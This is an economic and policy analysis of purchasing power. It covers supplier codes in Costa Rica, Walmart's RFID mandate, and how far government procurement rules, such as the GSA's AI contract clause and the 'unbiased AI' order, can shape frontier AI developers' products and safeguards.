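Alfaro-Ureña and colleagues offer the most detailed evidence on mandates. Their study covers 481 multinationals with subsidiaries in Costa Rica that each bought more than $1 million of inputs a year on average. Two research teams separately searched company reports and the press for new supplier requirements on working conditions. They found 165 requirements, which 135 of the companies introduced from 2009 to 2019. The economists linked these requirements to tax records of sales between firms and social security records of formal workers' pay.

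They then compared suppliers that were selling to a multinational in the year before its code with suppliers to other multinationals. The affected suppliers had a median of eight employees, and just over half were service firms.

A company might introduce a code when its Costa Rican suppliers were already in trouble. The economists therefore used codes that headquarters had imposed on suppliers worldwide as an instrument, since local conditions probably didn't determine their timing. A firm that sells to a multinational in a given year may also be having an unusually good year, so its sales would tend to fall afterwards anyway. In the simplest comparison, suppliers' sales rose before the code and fell after it. When the economists adjusted for having sold to any multinational in that year, the rise disappeared but the fall remained.

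| Outcome | Four years after the code | Four or more years after |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' total sales | −6.5% | −9.8% |
| Suppliers' employment | −6.2% | −8.6% |
| Monthly earnings, all continuing workers | +1.5% | +1.6% |
| Monthly earnings, lowest-paid quarter | +4.3% | +4.8% |
| Sales to the multinational, by suppliers that stayed | −5.7% | −6.9% |
| Sales to customers without such a code | −5.3% | −8.8% |

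The multinationals' codes changed suppliers' behaviour, and the lowest-paid workers who kept their jobs earned more. But suppliers also employed fewer people, and the number of low-paid workers fell by about 8% relative to high-paid ones. Some suppliers stopped selling to the multinational altogether. Including these suppliers, sales to multinationals with codes fell by 27% after four or more years.

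The last row of the table matters most for the spread of requirements. These codes cover everything a supplier produces, including what it sells to other customers, so a supplier can't comply by making a separate version. It must either convert or stop selling to the multinational. If it converts, its other customers face the higher costs too. Suppose low-paid labour makes up 15% of a cleaning company's costs. The economists estimate that the codes raised the cost of such labour by about 12%, which would add 1.8% to total costs. If the company raises its prices by 1.8%, and each 1% price rise reduces its sales by 3%, sales fall by 5.4%.

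Other customers may have bought less because of higher costs, or because a supplier that loses its biggest buyer may have to cut staff and equipment that it also used for them. In either case, the code affected private customers it didn't cover, but there is no sign that they began to demand better working conditions themselves.

Employment and sales both fell, which also helps to rule out one argument for the codes, that employers had been using their power over local workers to keep wages artificially low. If they had, a moderate forced wage increase should have attracted more workers and raised both employment and sales.

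### Who pays for the code

Comparing affected suppliers with other firms can't show the codes' effect on the whole economy. By 2019, suppliers to multinationals with codes produced 38% of domestic firms' output, enough to change wages and prices for everybody. The economists therefore built a model of the economy and fitted it to their estimates.

In a simplified version of the model, the higher labour costs benefit Costa Rican workers as a whole if β, the share of the cost increase that suppliers pass on to the multinational, is greater than Λ, the share of the country's spending that goes on goods from affected suppliers. They harm workers if β is smaller than Λ. This is because costs that foreign customers pay work like a tax on exports, which brings money into the country, while costs on goods sold at home work like a tax on Costa Rican shoppers. With the estimated β of 0.8, workers gain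 on average as long as less than 80% of domestic spending goes to affected suppliers.

In the full model, the codes raised workers' average real income by only 0.2%. The roughly 30% of low-paid workers who already worked for affected suppliers gained 8.1%, while the other 70% lost 3.1% through lower demand for their labour and higher prices. These figures are simulated and depend on the model's assumptions about how workers and firms respond. The data also leave out informal jobs, where employers may have found it easiest to evade the codes or dismiss people.

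The 2024 article's summary of this trade-off places the losses in sales and employment at firms that did not supply multinationals with codes, but the study itself measured those losses at the suppliers.

Costa Rica's result does not fully apply to a government that buys from its own country's firms. Costa Rica gains from the export-tax effect because foreigners, such as American multinationals, pay its suppliers' higher prices. If those suppliers charged their own government more, Costa Rican taxpayers would pay, and that gain would disappear. The requirement would then be worthwhile only if its intended benefits, such as better working conditions, exceeded its cost.

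### Walmart's radio tags

In 2003 Walmart, the world's largest retailer, told its top 100 suppliers to put radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags on the cases and pallets they sent it, starting in January 2005. An RFID tag carries a code that a scanner can read by radio, without a clear view of it. Walmart hoped to track stock automatically and keep its shelves full. The US defence department introduced a similar requirement for its suppliers at about the same time.

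Many suppliers responded by sticking tags on Walmart's cases just before the lorry left and changing nothing else, a practice the industry called "slap and ship". Walmart's warehouse chain, Sam's Club, later announced a fee for untagged pallets and then cut it sharply. By the end of the decade the original plan had stalled, and tagged cases had not become normal in the rest of the grocery trade.

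The cost model explains why the suppliers did so little. Suppose a shampoo maker ships 10 million cases a year, 2 million of them to Walmart, and tagging costs 30 cents a case. Tagging only Walmart's cases costs $600,000, plus perhaps $200,000 a year for a separate tagging station at the end of the warehouse. Tagging the other 8 million would cost another $2.4 million, and other retailers, which had no scanners, would pay nothing extra for tagged cases. Tagging only Walmart's cases is therefore cheaper. Separating them is easy because the tag goes on the outside of a finished box.

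The supplier could have used the tags to track its own stock, but that would have required tagging cases in the factory and rebuilding its software around the data. The investment would pay off only if most cases carried tags. In the meantime, the supplier paid for the tags and Walmart got most of the benefit. Walmart's size didn't solve this problem, because a bigger order meant paying for more tags and didn't make other retailers any more interested.

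Walmart also could not easily carry out its threat. Shoppers expect to find well-known brands, so dropping a leading shampoo over missing tags would have hurt Walmart as well as the supplier. A dominant buyer can depend on its main suppliers as much as they depend on it.

RFID did better in clothing, where shops stock each item in many sizes and colours and find it hard to keep count. Walmart began tagging jeans and underwear in 2010 and later tagged other goods too. Other clothing retailers also found it hard to keep count, so they had their own reason to want the tags.

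### What public buyers can copy

A company can usually stop ordering from a supplier as soon as its contract allows, without having to justify the decision. A government normally has to choose suppliers through open competition and treat bidders equally, and losing bidders can challenge its decisions. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office has up to 100 days to rule on such a challenge. Agencies can end a contract early for their own convenience, but to bar a firm from future contracts, they need formal grounds and must give the firm a chance to respond.

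Public buyers can narrow the gap in speed, though, by writing clear conditions in advance. San Francisco was ready to stop buying Macs within weeks of Apple's withdrawal from the EPEAT registry, because the city's rule already named the registry and any official could check whether a product was listed. Public buyers still lack a private buyer's freedom to drop a supplier that seems untrustworthy despite meeting every written condition.

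Private buyers also often check compliance more thoroughly than governments do. In 2015 Costa Rica had 92 labour inspectors, and the labour ministry said they were too few to inspect even 10% of firms. Two years later, a quarter of formal employees still earned less than the legal minimum. Multinationals commonly pay for regular visits to their suppliers. Research cited by Alfaro Ureña and colleagues found that multinationals significantly improved their Bangladeshi suppliers' compliance with the law by enforcing rules on safety committees.

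Governments could copy this, and sometimes have. The US Department of Agriculture's purchasing agency tests every lot of ground beef it buys for schools, which is stricter than many private codes. A public buyer could audit a random sample of suppliers and pay for the audits itself. This would ease the shortage of auditors and the burden on small firms, which held back outside audits of defence contractors, and would avoid the conflict of interest in Walmart's system.

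The law limits what a government may demand of suppliers more than how it checks compliance. A multinational can require a supplier to pay all its workers a certain wage, including those working on other customers' orders. Under the European Union's 2014 purchasing directive, public buyers' conditions must relate to what they are buying, so a city can set conditions for the people who clean its offices but can't generally require a cleaning company to adopt a social policy for its whole business. The US, by contrast, applied its rule on recruiting minority workers to a contractor's whole workforce.

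Where a public buyer cannot lawfully set conditions on a supplier's sales to other customers, it may get a similar result by choosing requirements that are hard to confine to its own orders. For example, a requirement that an operating system be accessible needs no clause about other customers, because the supplier is unlikely to make a separate version for the government. A supplier could easily tag only the boxes it ships to the government, so extending a tagging requirement to other customers would need such a clause, which a European city would struggle to write lawfully.

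## How much buying power do governments have over frontier AI developers?

Governments are small customers of the companies that train the most capable AI models. The clearest figure comes from the prospectus that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Government agency contracts bring in less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, a Reuters report on the prospectus carried by Mint. But governments can also affect what a developer earns from its other customers.

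### Anthropic's government revenue

The dollar amount depends on which year the company meant. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, puts Anthropic's revenue at about $35 billion for the 12 months to September 2026, which would make its government revenue less than $350 million. Its revenue in 2025 was only $4.6 billion, which would make its government revenue less than $46 million.

The 1% figure may leave out agencies that buy Claude through a cloud provider. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell the models, bill the customer themselves and keep a fee. These sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). If the 1% covers only direct contracts, governments could account for up to 1/52, or 1.9%, of direct sales. Even on the generous assumption that their share of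 cloud sales is three times as high, they would account for about 3.8% of total revenue (0.52 × 1.9% + 0.48 × 5.8%).

A figure for 2026 would also reflect a political dispute. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Yet the founders wrote in the prospectus that Anthropic works with the federal government, "many state governments, and U.S. allies", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026).

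Large private customers matter much more than governments. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) reports that Anthropic's five biggest customers brought in about 25% of its revenue from January to September 2026. That is an average of 5% each, at least five times as much as all the government contracts the company counts.

### OpenAI's contracts and their ceilings

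OpenAI is still a private company, so outsiders have to compare individual contracts with unaudited revenue figures. In June 2025 the Pentagon gave it an award worth up to $200 million to develop prototype AI systems. That is the most the Pentagon can spend under the agreement as written. It legally committed $1,999,998 when it signed, according to the contract database HigherGov. Breaking Defense (2025) noted that the work was due to finish by July 2026, whereas many large Pentagon technology contracts spread their headline value over several years.

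OpenAI's annual revenue is harder to pin down. Press reports often give a run rate, which converts recent sales into a yearly pace. TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security* (2025) put it at $10 billion in June 2025. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) cites an unnamed person for that quarter's figure, which is a pace of $40 billion a year. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) describes the run rate as unchanged since the end of September. If so, the figure of nearly $70 billion that Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in late September, citing unnamed sources, was too high.

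| OpenAI's yearly revenue | Kind of figure | Pentagon ceiling ($200 million) as a share | Money obligated at signing ($2 million) as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion, June 2025 | Run rate, unaudited | 2% | 0.02% |
| $40 billion, third quarter of 2026 × 4 | Unnamed source | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| $50 billion, November 2026 | Run rate, unaudited | 0.4% | 0.004% |
| $70 billion, September 2026 | Unnamed sources, probably too high | 0.3% | 0.003% |

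The Pentagon may have obligated more money later, and OpenAI has other government customers. But governments would have to spend $2.5 billion a year, more than 12 times the Pentagon ceiling, to account for 5% of a $50 billion run rate.

Some federal use brings AI developers almost no revenue. In August 2025 the GSA announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would each offer their chatbots to federal agencies for $1 an agency. At that price, several hundred agencies would bring each company several hundred dollars. To use invented figures, if a million officials used chatbots that normally cost $300 a year per user, their use would be worth $300 million a year, or 0.6% of OpenAI's run rate. A company that charges $1 an agency presumably expects something else in return, such as later sales at full price or the reputation of serving the government.

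### Shares in the earlier cases

Governments account for a far smaller share of frontier developers' revenue than of US maintenance and repair construction, where their share is 26%. Their share is also far below the 8 to 18% of organic food that public bodies bought in Sweden.

The federal share of frontier developers' revenue could grow, but it would be only about 8% for Anthropic and OpenAI combined even if agencies spent a tenth of their 2021 information technology budget on the two companies. Eyre's *Promoting Competition in Federal AI Procurement*, which argues that the federal government can shape markets through its purchases, puts that year's spending at more than $92 billion, a tenth of which is about $9.2 billion. Anthropic's revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, given in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), is a pace of about $68 billion a year. Adding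 OpenAI's $50 billion gives about $118 billion. The comparison is rough because the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently.

But a customer that provides a small share of a supplier's revenue may still affect the whole company. US companies that won green federal contracts cut their emissions per dollar of assets, although those contracts brought in only about 0.04% of the average winner's revenue. If the contracts caused the cuts, a small customer can sometimes change what a supplier does, probably when the change costs little or is useful for other reasons.

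### Leverage through other companies

A government that buys little from a developer may still buy a lot from the developer's customers. Banks, consultancies, weapons makers and cloud providers use frontier models, and many also hold federal contracts. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) describes a US Department of Energy clause on "unbiased AI" that applies to subcontractors at every tier. Even without such a clause, a contractor can face penalties under the False Claims Act if a fault in the AI it buys makes one of its statements to the government false. Contractors therefore have reason to require audit rights, incident reporting and limits on training with government data in their contracts with developers.

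The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic threatened the company's business well beyond government work. When the Pentagon announced that it would designate Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth described the consequences broadly. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) reported that his description, taken literally, would have forced a chipmaker vital to Anthropic to stop selling to it, but that the formal notice could be much narrower.

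Anthropic estimated that this indirect threat was much larger than the direct one. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a federal court that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue from Pentagon work were at risk. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports that the government's actions could cost "multiple billions" across the whole business, depending on how strictly customers interpreted them. Anthropic was asking the court to stop the Pentagon, so it had reason to emphasise the damage. Its estimates also cover the harm from being blacklisted, not what a company would lose by declining an ordinary purchasing requirement.

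### Approval, classified work and regulation

A government's purchasing decisions can reassure private customers about a supplier or put them off. After the designation, the analyst Dan Ives told Fortune (2026) that companies would put "pencils down" on projects with Anthropic. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

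Anthropic's total sales don't show that customers generally pulled back. Its revenue grew by more than 140% in the second quarter of 2026, to $11.56 billion, and by 47% in the third, so third-quarter revenue was more than triple that of the first quarter, when the dispute began. Sales might have grown faster without the dispute, and the courts may have reassured some customers. In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, but in September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and the company asked the full court to rehear the case.

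Only governments can also offer developers access to classified work. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon with AI for classified systems. OpenAI's account describes a planned working group in which AI developers and cloud providers would discuss new capabilities with military officials. A developer might value this access, and early knowledge of what the government wants, more than the revenue.

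The government's strongest powers are separate from its purchasing. Losing every government contract would have affected less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, but when the Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on two of the company's most advanced models in June 2026, Anthropic switched both off for all customers. It had no other way to comply in time, according to a software executive quoted by ITPro. The department later lifted the restrictions.

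The effect of purchasing is harder to isolate because a developer that accepts a government's contract terms may be trying to keep the sale, or to stay on good terms with the officials who decide about exports, mergers and safety rules. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool* reports that, at a hearing in March 2026, a Justice Department lawyer declined to promise that the government would take no further action against Anthropic before the next court date.

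### Is voluntary testing voluntary for a supplier?

An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the US government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing. Tillipman argues that the government can still make the testing compulsory through its purchasing, because it is the largest buyer, writes the buying rules and controls access to federal business.

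Suppose two developers offer equally good systems for a $100 million contract, and the agency gives 5 points out of 100 to bidders whose models have been through the testing. If only one developer takes part, it wins the whole contract, so both have a strong reason to volunteer. Once every serious bidder takes part, the agency can make the testing a requirement without losing any of them. Agencies have a motive to do this because they seldom have the expertise to test a frontier model themselves, and officials don't want to be responsible for choosing a model that is later used in a major cyberattack.

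This is a good account of how a preference can become a condition of selling to the government. FedRAMP, the security review for cloud services, developed roughly this way. Tillipman's other precedents are weaker. The Pentagon suspended its outside cybersecurity audits three weeks after the article appeared. Tillipman writes that federal risk frameworks outlast the administrations that create them, but the White House had cancelled the secure-software attestation in January. Tillipman also credits Section 508 with reshaping the commercial market, though there is little evidence of this outside mass-market software.

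Developers also have reasons to volunteer that don't depend on federal sales. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the Commerce Department test their models, before either had its $200 million Pentagon award. Tillipman acknowledges that companies that join early can help write the terms, and that a working voluntary scheme is their best argument against a mandatory one. Anthropic publicly praised the June order while it was fighting the government in court, which is hard to explain by its federal revenue alone, although it may have hoped to win agencies back.

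The cost of taking part depends on whether the 30 days of government testing delay the commercial release. If a new model would raise Anthropic's sales by 10%, or $6.8 billion a year at its recent pace, a month's delay would cost about $570 million, more than the company earns from governments in a year. If officials can test the model while the developer finishes its own checks, no sales are lost to delay, and even a small customer could persuade the company to cooperate.

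### Buying together and asking for opposite things

Cities have found that they have little buying power alone. Royall (2025), in *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI*, describes a team in San Antonio, Texas, that ran nearly 30 trials of new technology over seven years. When the team added responsible-AI conditions to the city's larger purchases, it soon found it lacked the market leverage to make them work. Royall recommends cooperative purchasing, in which many governments buy through one competitively awarded contract. American states and cities already buy office supplies and cloud services this way. The GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies, has begun to share information from AI suppliers and draft common contract terms.

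Pooling buying power helps most when compliance has a fixed cost. Suppose cities require tests that would cost a developer $20 million, and each city brings it $1 million a year in profit. No single city could persuade the developer to run the tests, but 50 cities acting together could. Pooling helps much less when the requirement lowers the developer's private sales, because the cities' combined $50 million is tiny compared with profits on tens of billions of dollars of revenue.

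Pooling their purchases would turn governments' many small threats to leave into one larger threat, but it wouldn't raise their total share unless they bought more. Anthropic's founders list federal, state and allied customers together, so the figure of less than 1% may already include them all. Public procurement is 12.7% of GDP in OECD countries, so if governments bought AI in proportion to their weight in the economy, their combined share would be at least ten times Anthropic's current figure. Allied governments would still be in a weak bargaining position over American models, because the US government can cut off their supply, as the June export restrictions showed.

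Public buyers can also weaken each other's influence. Suppose the federal government accounts for 0.6% of a developer's revenue and the states for 0.3%. If both ask for the same test, 0.9% of revenue depends on it. But if the federal government penalises a feature that the states require, the developer must build separate versions or give up one of the customers, and neither side's requirement is backed by the other's spending.

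Such conflicts are already possible. California has ordered its own vetting of AI suppliers, while federal agencies require models to follow the administration's "unbiased AI" principles. If the state asked developers to correct for discrimination in a way that federal officials considered ideological, developers would face conflicting requirements for the same model. Parts of the federal government have also taken conflicting positions. One office in the Commerce Department tests Anthropic's models under a cooperative agreement, while the Pentagon calls the company a security risk.

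### What would a developer give up to keep the government's business?

The argument that governments have little leverage starts with their share of developers' revenue. If governments account for 1% of a developer's revenue and government and private sales are equally profitable, a requirement that loses the developer more than about 1% of its private sales isn't worth accepting for the government's money alone. Anthropic refused to lift its limits on surveillance and weapons even though it expected to lose hundreds of millions of dollars in Pentagon work. Developers also impose terms on the government. According to TechSpot, the Pentagon's 2025 award to OpenAI required the Pentagon to follow the company's usage policies, and Fortune (2026) reported that in the February talks the government was willing to let OpenAI build its own layers of safeguards.

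Events in the same week support the opposite case. OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's break with Anthropic, so the government had another supplier ready. Such competition gives a small buyer more influence than its spending suggests, because a developer that refuses a condition loses the business to a rival. Eyre similarly argues that bidders that lose a contract may adopt its conditions so they can compete for the next one.

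The government's indirect influence can increase the revenue a developer stands to lose by refusing a condition. If Rao's "multiple billions" meant $3 billion and Anthropic's 2026 revenue is about $50 billion, the company's potential loss would be 6% of revenue, at least six times its direct government sales. A developer that expected a loss of that size would accept a more expensive condition than the contract alone could justify. But officials can't credibly threaten such a loss over every clause, and when they threatened Anthropic with it, the company went to court instead of giving in.

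On these figures, governments can probably persuade developers to pay for tests, documents and security records, whose costs don't rise with private sales. They are much less likely to get a developer to remove a profitable feature for all customers, unless refusing would also risk its other business or its legal permission to sell.

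## Would requirements for government AI change the AI sold to everyone?

Governments can probably persuade AI developers to pay for some tests and documents, but other customers benefit only if the results affect the product they buy. All customers share some layers of an AI service, while a developer can change others for a single customer at little cost.

At each layer, a developer can change the product for everybody, make a separate government version or stop selling to the government. In the invented examples below, government sales bring a developer $100 million a year in profit.

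### What a separate version of each layer costs

The most expensive layer is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and determine how the model responds. Developers usually give all customers the same weights because training costs so much. Suppose a government wants a model trained without a certain collection of books. The developer makes $100 million in profit from the government, and a second training run would cost $500 million, so it won't train a separate model. If leaving the books out of everyone's model would cost it $250 million in profits from private customers, it will give up the government's business. If private customers wouldn't notice, it will leave the books out for everyone.

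Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples. It produces a second set of weights for far less money than training a new model, and Anthropic already sells models that it made for US national security agencies. But the developer has to test the second model separately and repeat the fine-tuning and testing whenever it replaces the underlying model. The second model also needs its own servers, which can't process other customers' requests during quiet hours.

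A system prompt gives the model written instructions before the user's first message. A filter is a separate program that blocks certain requests or answers. A developer can change either for one customer at little cost. If agencies want a chatbot that never recommends a brand, the developer can add a sentence to the government's prompt and leave the commercial chatbot unchanged.

Hosting covers where the service runs and who can see the data. Separate hosting is expensive, but the large cloud providers have already built it for the US government. Private customers get the same protection only if they want it too. For example, a bank may insist that a developer never train models on its data, but a developer that promised this to every user would lose a lot of training material.

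Documentation costs the same to write however many customers read it. Once a developer has described a model's weaknesses for an agency, publishing the description costs almost nothing. However, the developer may prefer to give it to the agency in confidence, and then private buyers learn nothing from it.

Some practices, such as protecting model weights from theft, need to cover the whole company. A thief needs only one copy, so guarding the government's copy achieves little if the others are exposed. A rule that covered only the systems serving the government would have this flaw, much as defence contractors often limited their cybersecurity audits to part of their network. Testing a shared model before release can protect all its users, but testing the government's version after the commercial launch may not. Even an early test helps only if the developer fixes the problems it finds or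 delays the release.

| Layer | Cost of a separate government version | Example of a requirement | Likely result if enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and shared weights | A second training run | Leave certain texts out of the training data | Everybody's model changes, or the developer declines the sale |
| Fine-tuning | Moderate, plus extra tests and servers | Understand military terms | Government only |
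| Prompts and filters | Almost nothing | Never recommend a brand | Government only |
| Hosting and data handling | High, but cloud providers have already paid much of it | Keep data in the United States | Government only, unless business customers want it |
| Documentation | Little to save by separating | Describe known weaknesses | Everybody, if the developer publishes it |
| Company-wide practices | No real separation while customers share the same weights | Protect weights, test before release | Everybody, if the rule covers all copies and applies before release |

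Developers don't publish the cost of each layer, so these predictions are based on how the services work. They also assume that meeting the requirement costs less than the government's business is worth.

### Three versions of the GSA clause

The General Services Administration's clause for language models, 552.239-7001, is a useful test because the agency changed it twice in seven months. The agency published the first draft on 6 March 2026 as a proposed addition to the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts through which agencies buy commercial products. It published a revision on 17 June. The final text, issued on 28 September, took effect on 19 October. The agency plans to add the clause to the Schedule on 6 November, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

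The final version is a "class deviation", a change to the agency's buying rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. FedScoop notes that it remains policy until the agency withdraws it or makes it a regulation, so a developer has less reason to redesign a product around it than around a permanent rule.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | The government buys AI, or a contractor uses it to do the work | A language model processes government data, with two exceptions | The government buys a system in which the model is a "material feature", and its data goes directly into or comes out of the model |
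| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Contractors must maximise the use of systems under US control, but may use low-risk foreign components | Similar preference for US systems, with exceptions for some open-source models and components |
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the unbiased AI principles | A duty to ensure that the model follows them | "Reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity |
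| Suppliers behind the contractor | The contractor answers for all of them | Separate duties for four kinds of supplier | Duties for subcontractors that handle government data |

The table draws on the March draft (GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026) and on two comparisons by lawyers. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) covers the first revision, and Mondaq (2026) covers the second.

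The narrower scope removed much of the clause's reach into private markets. Under the March draft, a consultancy that used a chatbot to write a report for an agency would have been responsible for the chatbot supplier's compliance. The government could therefore have influenced developers through thousands of contractors, even though it buys little from developers directly. The final clause doesn't apply to a contractor's internal tools if the government isn't buying or using them, even if some government data incidentally passes through them.

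Changes to the ownership rules had the opposite effect. The March draft gave the government exclusive use of any model fine-tuned for it. If an agency had paid for a model that read handwritten forms well, the developer couldn't have sold the same model to a hospital. This would have blocked improvements that might otherwise have spread to private buyers. *Comments on Proposed GSAR Clause 552.239-7001* (2026), from the technology trade association TechNet, objected that firms couldn't reuse their own innovations for other customers. Under the final clause, a developer keeps general improvements that don't contain, derive from or reveal government data. The government still owns work made specifically for it, so the hospital could benefit from a better general method but perhaps not from the agency's model.

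### Why companies warned of federal-only versions

TechNet told the agency in April that the March draft would require contractors to maintain a "parallel, government-only product". AI companies typically run one service for many customers, update it continuously and apply the same security controls to everyone. The draft called for tools to record every use of government data, controls for rejecting personal information and strict limits on which employees could see agencies' data. TechNet argued that these features could require new interfaces and raise costs.

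The Foundation for American Innovation's *GSA and the Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* warned of "federal-only product forks", fewer suppliers, slower updates and higher prices. The think tank recommended applying a short set of rules on data protection and incident reporting to every contract and leaving other requirements to individual orders.

The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, made a similar complaint about the June draft. It focused on the records a service produces about its own operation, such as errors and usage, which companies use to fix faults and detect attacks. The draft treated many of these records as government property, so a company might have needed a separate government configuration to keep control of its other records.

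Two of these groups represent companies that would bear the costs, and the third, a think tank, favours lighter rules. None gave cost estimates. But their warnings fit the model, in which a high cost of separation leads a supplier to convert its whole product or leave the market. None of the groups predicted conversion, probably because giving every customer ownership of the service's operating records would cost developers even more than making a separate version.

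The Business Software Alliance also says that companies generally design global AI products to satisfy several countries' laws at once. This is consistent with the warnings about separate versions, because one design works when large markets have compatible requirements, whereas GSA's ownership terms were unusual and came from a small customer.

Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports warnings that companies might seek government business outside GSA. A supplier that rejects one agency's contract terms may therefore still sell to the government.

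Suppliers could also charge the government more. The June draft let the government test a model for bias without revealing how it tested, unless it used the results to end the contract. The contractor would then have had to pay for removing the system. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small software companies, predicted that suppliers would raise their prices to cover this risk.

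The final clause limits that charge to 25% of the affected order. If a $1 million order has a 5% chance of ending this way, the expected charge is at most 0.05 × $250,000 = $12,500, or 1.25% of the price. A large developer could easily absorb that cost, but a small one might still avoid the contract because it couldn't afford to lose $250,000.

### How little of the clause concerns frontier safety

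Frontier safety is about the dangers of the most capable models, such as help with building biological weapons or carrying out serious cyberattacks. The GSA clause has a different purpose. Its title in March referred to safeguarding "artificial intelligence systems", but by June it referred to safeguarding "data" within them. The final version mainly covers who owns government data, where it can go, who can see it and what happens after a security incident.

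None of the final provisions described by Wiley, Mondaq, FedScoop or MeriTalk requires a developer to test for dangerous capabilities, protect its weights from theft or delay the release of an unsafe model. These are the company-wide practices most likely to benefit private customers if a government required them.

The closest provision requires the contractor to tell the government within seven days about any material change that substantially weakens a model's safety guardrails. The contractor doesn't have to reverse the change, and private customers don't receive the notice. The government can also run its own tests, including for safety, and suspend its use of a model at any time. Suspending use protects agencies but wouldn't affect a bank using the same model.

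The March draft also asked contractors to make a reasonable effort to give agencies 30 days with a major new model before withdrawing the old one. This would have given agencies time to check that their systems still worked. But contractors could have started selling the new model to everyone else immediately, so the 30 days would not have served as pre-release testing that could keep a dangerous model off the market.

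Some ordinary features could still spread. MeriTalk reports that when a system works through intermediate steps, such as searching documents, the contractor must provide a summary of the recorded steps, though not of the model's internal reasoning. A bank might value the same record when investigating a mistake, and a developer that has already built the feature could offer it to the bank at little cost. However, the clause requires only "commercially reasonable" means of oversight, so a developer that already keeps such records may not have to change much.

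### The "unbiased AI" order

President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025 directed agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth seeking" and "ideological neutrality", as quoted by the digital rights group EFF (2026). If the order made commercial models more neutral, its requirement would have spread to the private market.

The order can affect a system's prompt or the model's weights. A developer could use a prompt that only agencies' systems receive to tell a chatbot to present both sides of a political argument. But the June draft of the GSA clause also prohibited embedding ideological judgments through the choice of training data. The Association for Competitive Technology objected that every developer has to choose its data, so almost any model might seem to break the rule. Taken seriously, the draft would have forced a developer to change the weights that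 all its customers share or give up the government's business.

The order left developers easier options. It allowed ideological judgments that users asked for or could readily see, and let suppliers explain their choices by disclosing prompts and evaluations. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum of 11 December 2025, M-26-04, told agencies to write the principles into contracts. It asked mainly for documents that large developers already had, such as acceptable-use policies and model cards (published descriptions of a model). The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the memorandum also recognised that agencies often buy through intermediaries, and advised them to avoid demanding model weights where practicable.

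OpenAI and Anthropic both published political-bias evaluations after the order but before the memorandum. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 showed 30% less bias than its earlier models on about 500 questions covering 100 topics. Anthropic's November evaluation compared a model's answers to matched requests from opposing political sides, and Anthropic released the test for others to use. If the order prompted these publications, it also gave private buyers information they could use.

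The timing is weaker evidence that the order changed the models. OpenAI released GPT-5 15 days after the order, so it couldn't have trained the model in response. Anthropic said it had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024. Meta had announced in April 2025, three months before the order, that it was trying to correct a left-leaning bias in its Llama models.

The companies may have anticipated the order, since Trump had called for AI free of "ideological bias" in January 2025. They may also have been responding to users who disliked political lectures, or to politicians who could affect much more of their business than sales to the government. A useful test would be whether Claude's answers changed after February 2026, when federal agencies had to stop using it. Even that test could mislead, because Anthropic may have hoped to win the agencies back.

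The final GSA clause dropped the list of principles but still requires contractors to aim for accuracy and objectivity, which most customers want anyway. However, the order still binds agencies (Will 2026, *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). The clause also still requires contractors to provide documents related to the principles on request, and lets the government test for "unsolicited ideological content".

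Since the government doesn't have to say what it counts as ideological, a developer can't easily build a model to pass. The Business Software Alliance also saw a conflict in the June draft, which told contractors to reduce bias but seemed to discourage them from filtering the model's answers. A cautious developer might change as little as possible, and only in the government's version.

### How buying rules can spread weaker safeguards

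The same routes can make private customers' AI less safe. The March draft gave the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's own policies. The agency published the draft soon after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. That dispute reportedly began when the Pentagon demanded access for "all lawful purposes", according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*.

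The effect would have depended on whether a safeguard was a separate filter or trained into the model. A developer could remove a filter for agencies and keep it for everyone else, so weaker filtering needn't spread to other customers. But training also teaches models to refuse some requests. Another law firm, Ward & Berry, points out in *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause* that a developer can't easily disable these safeguards without changing how the model works in other ways.

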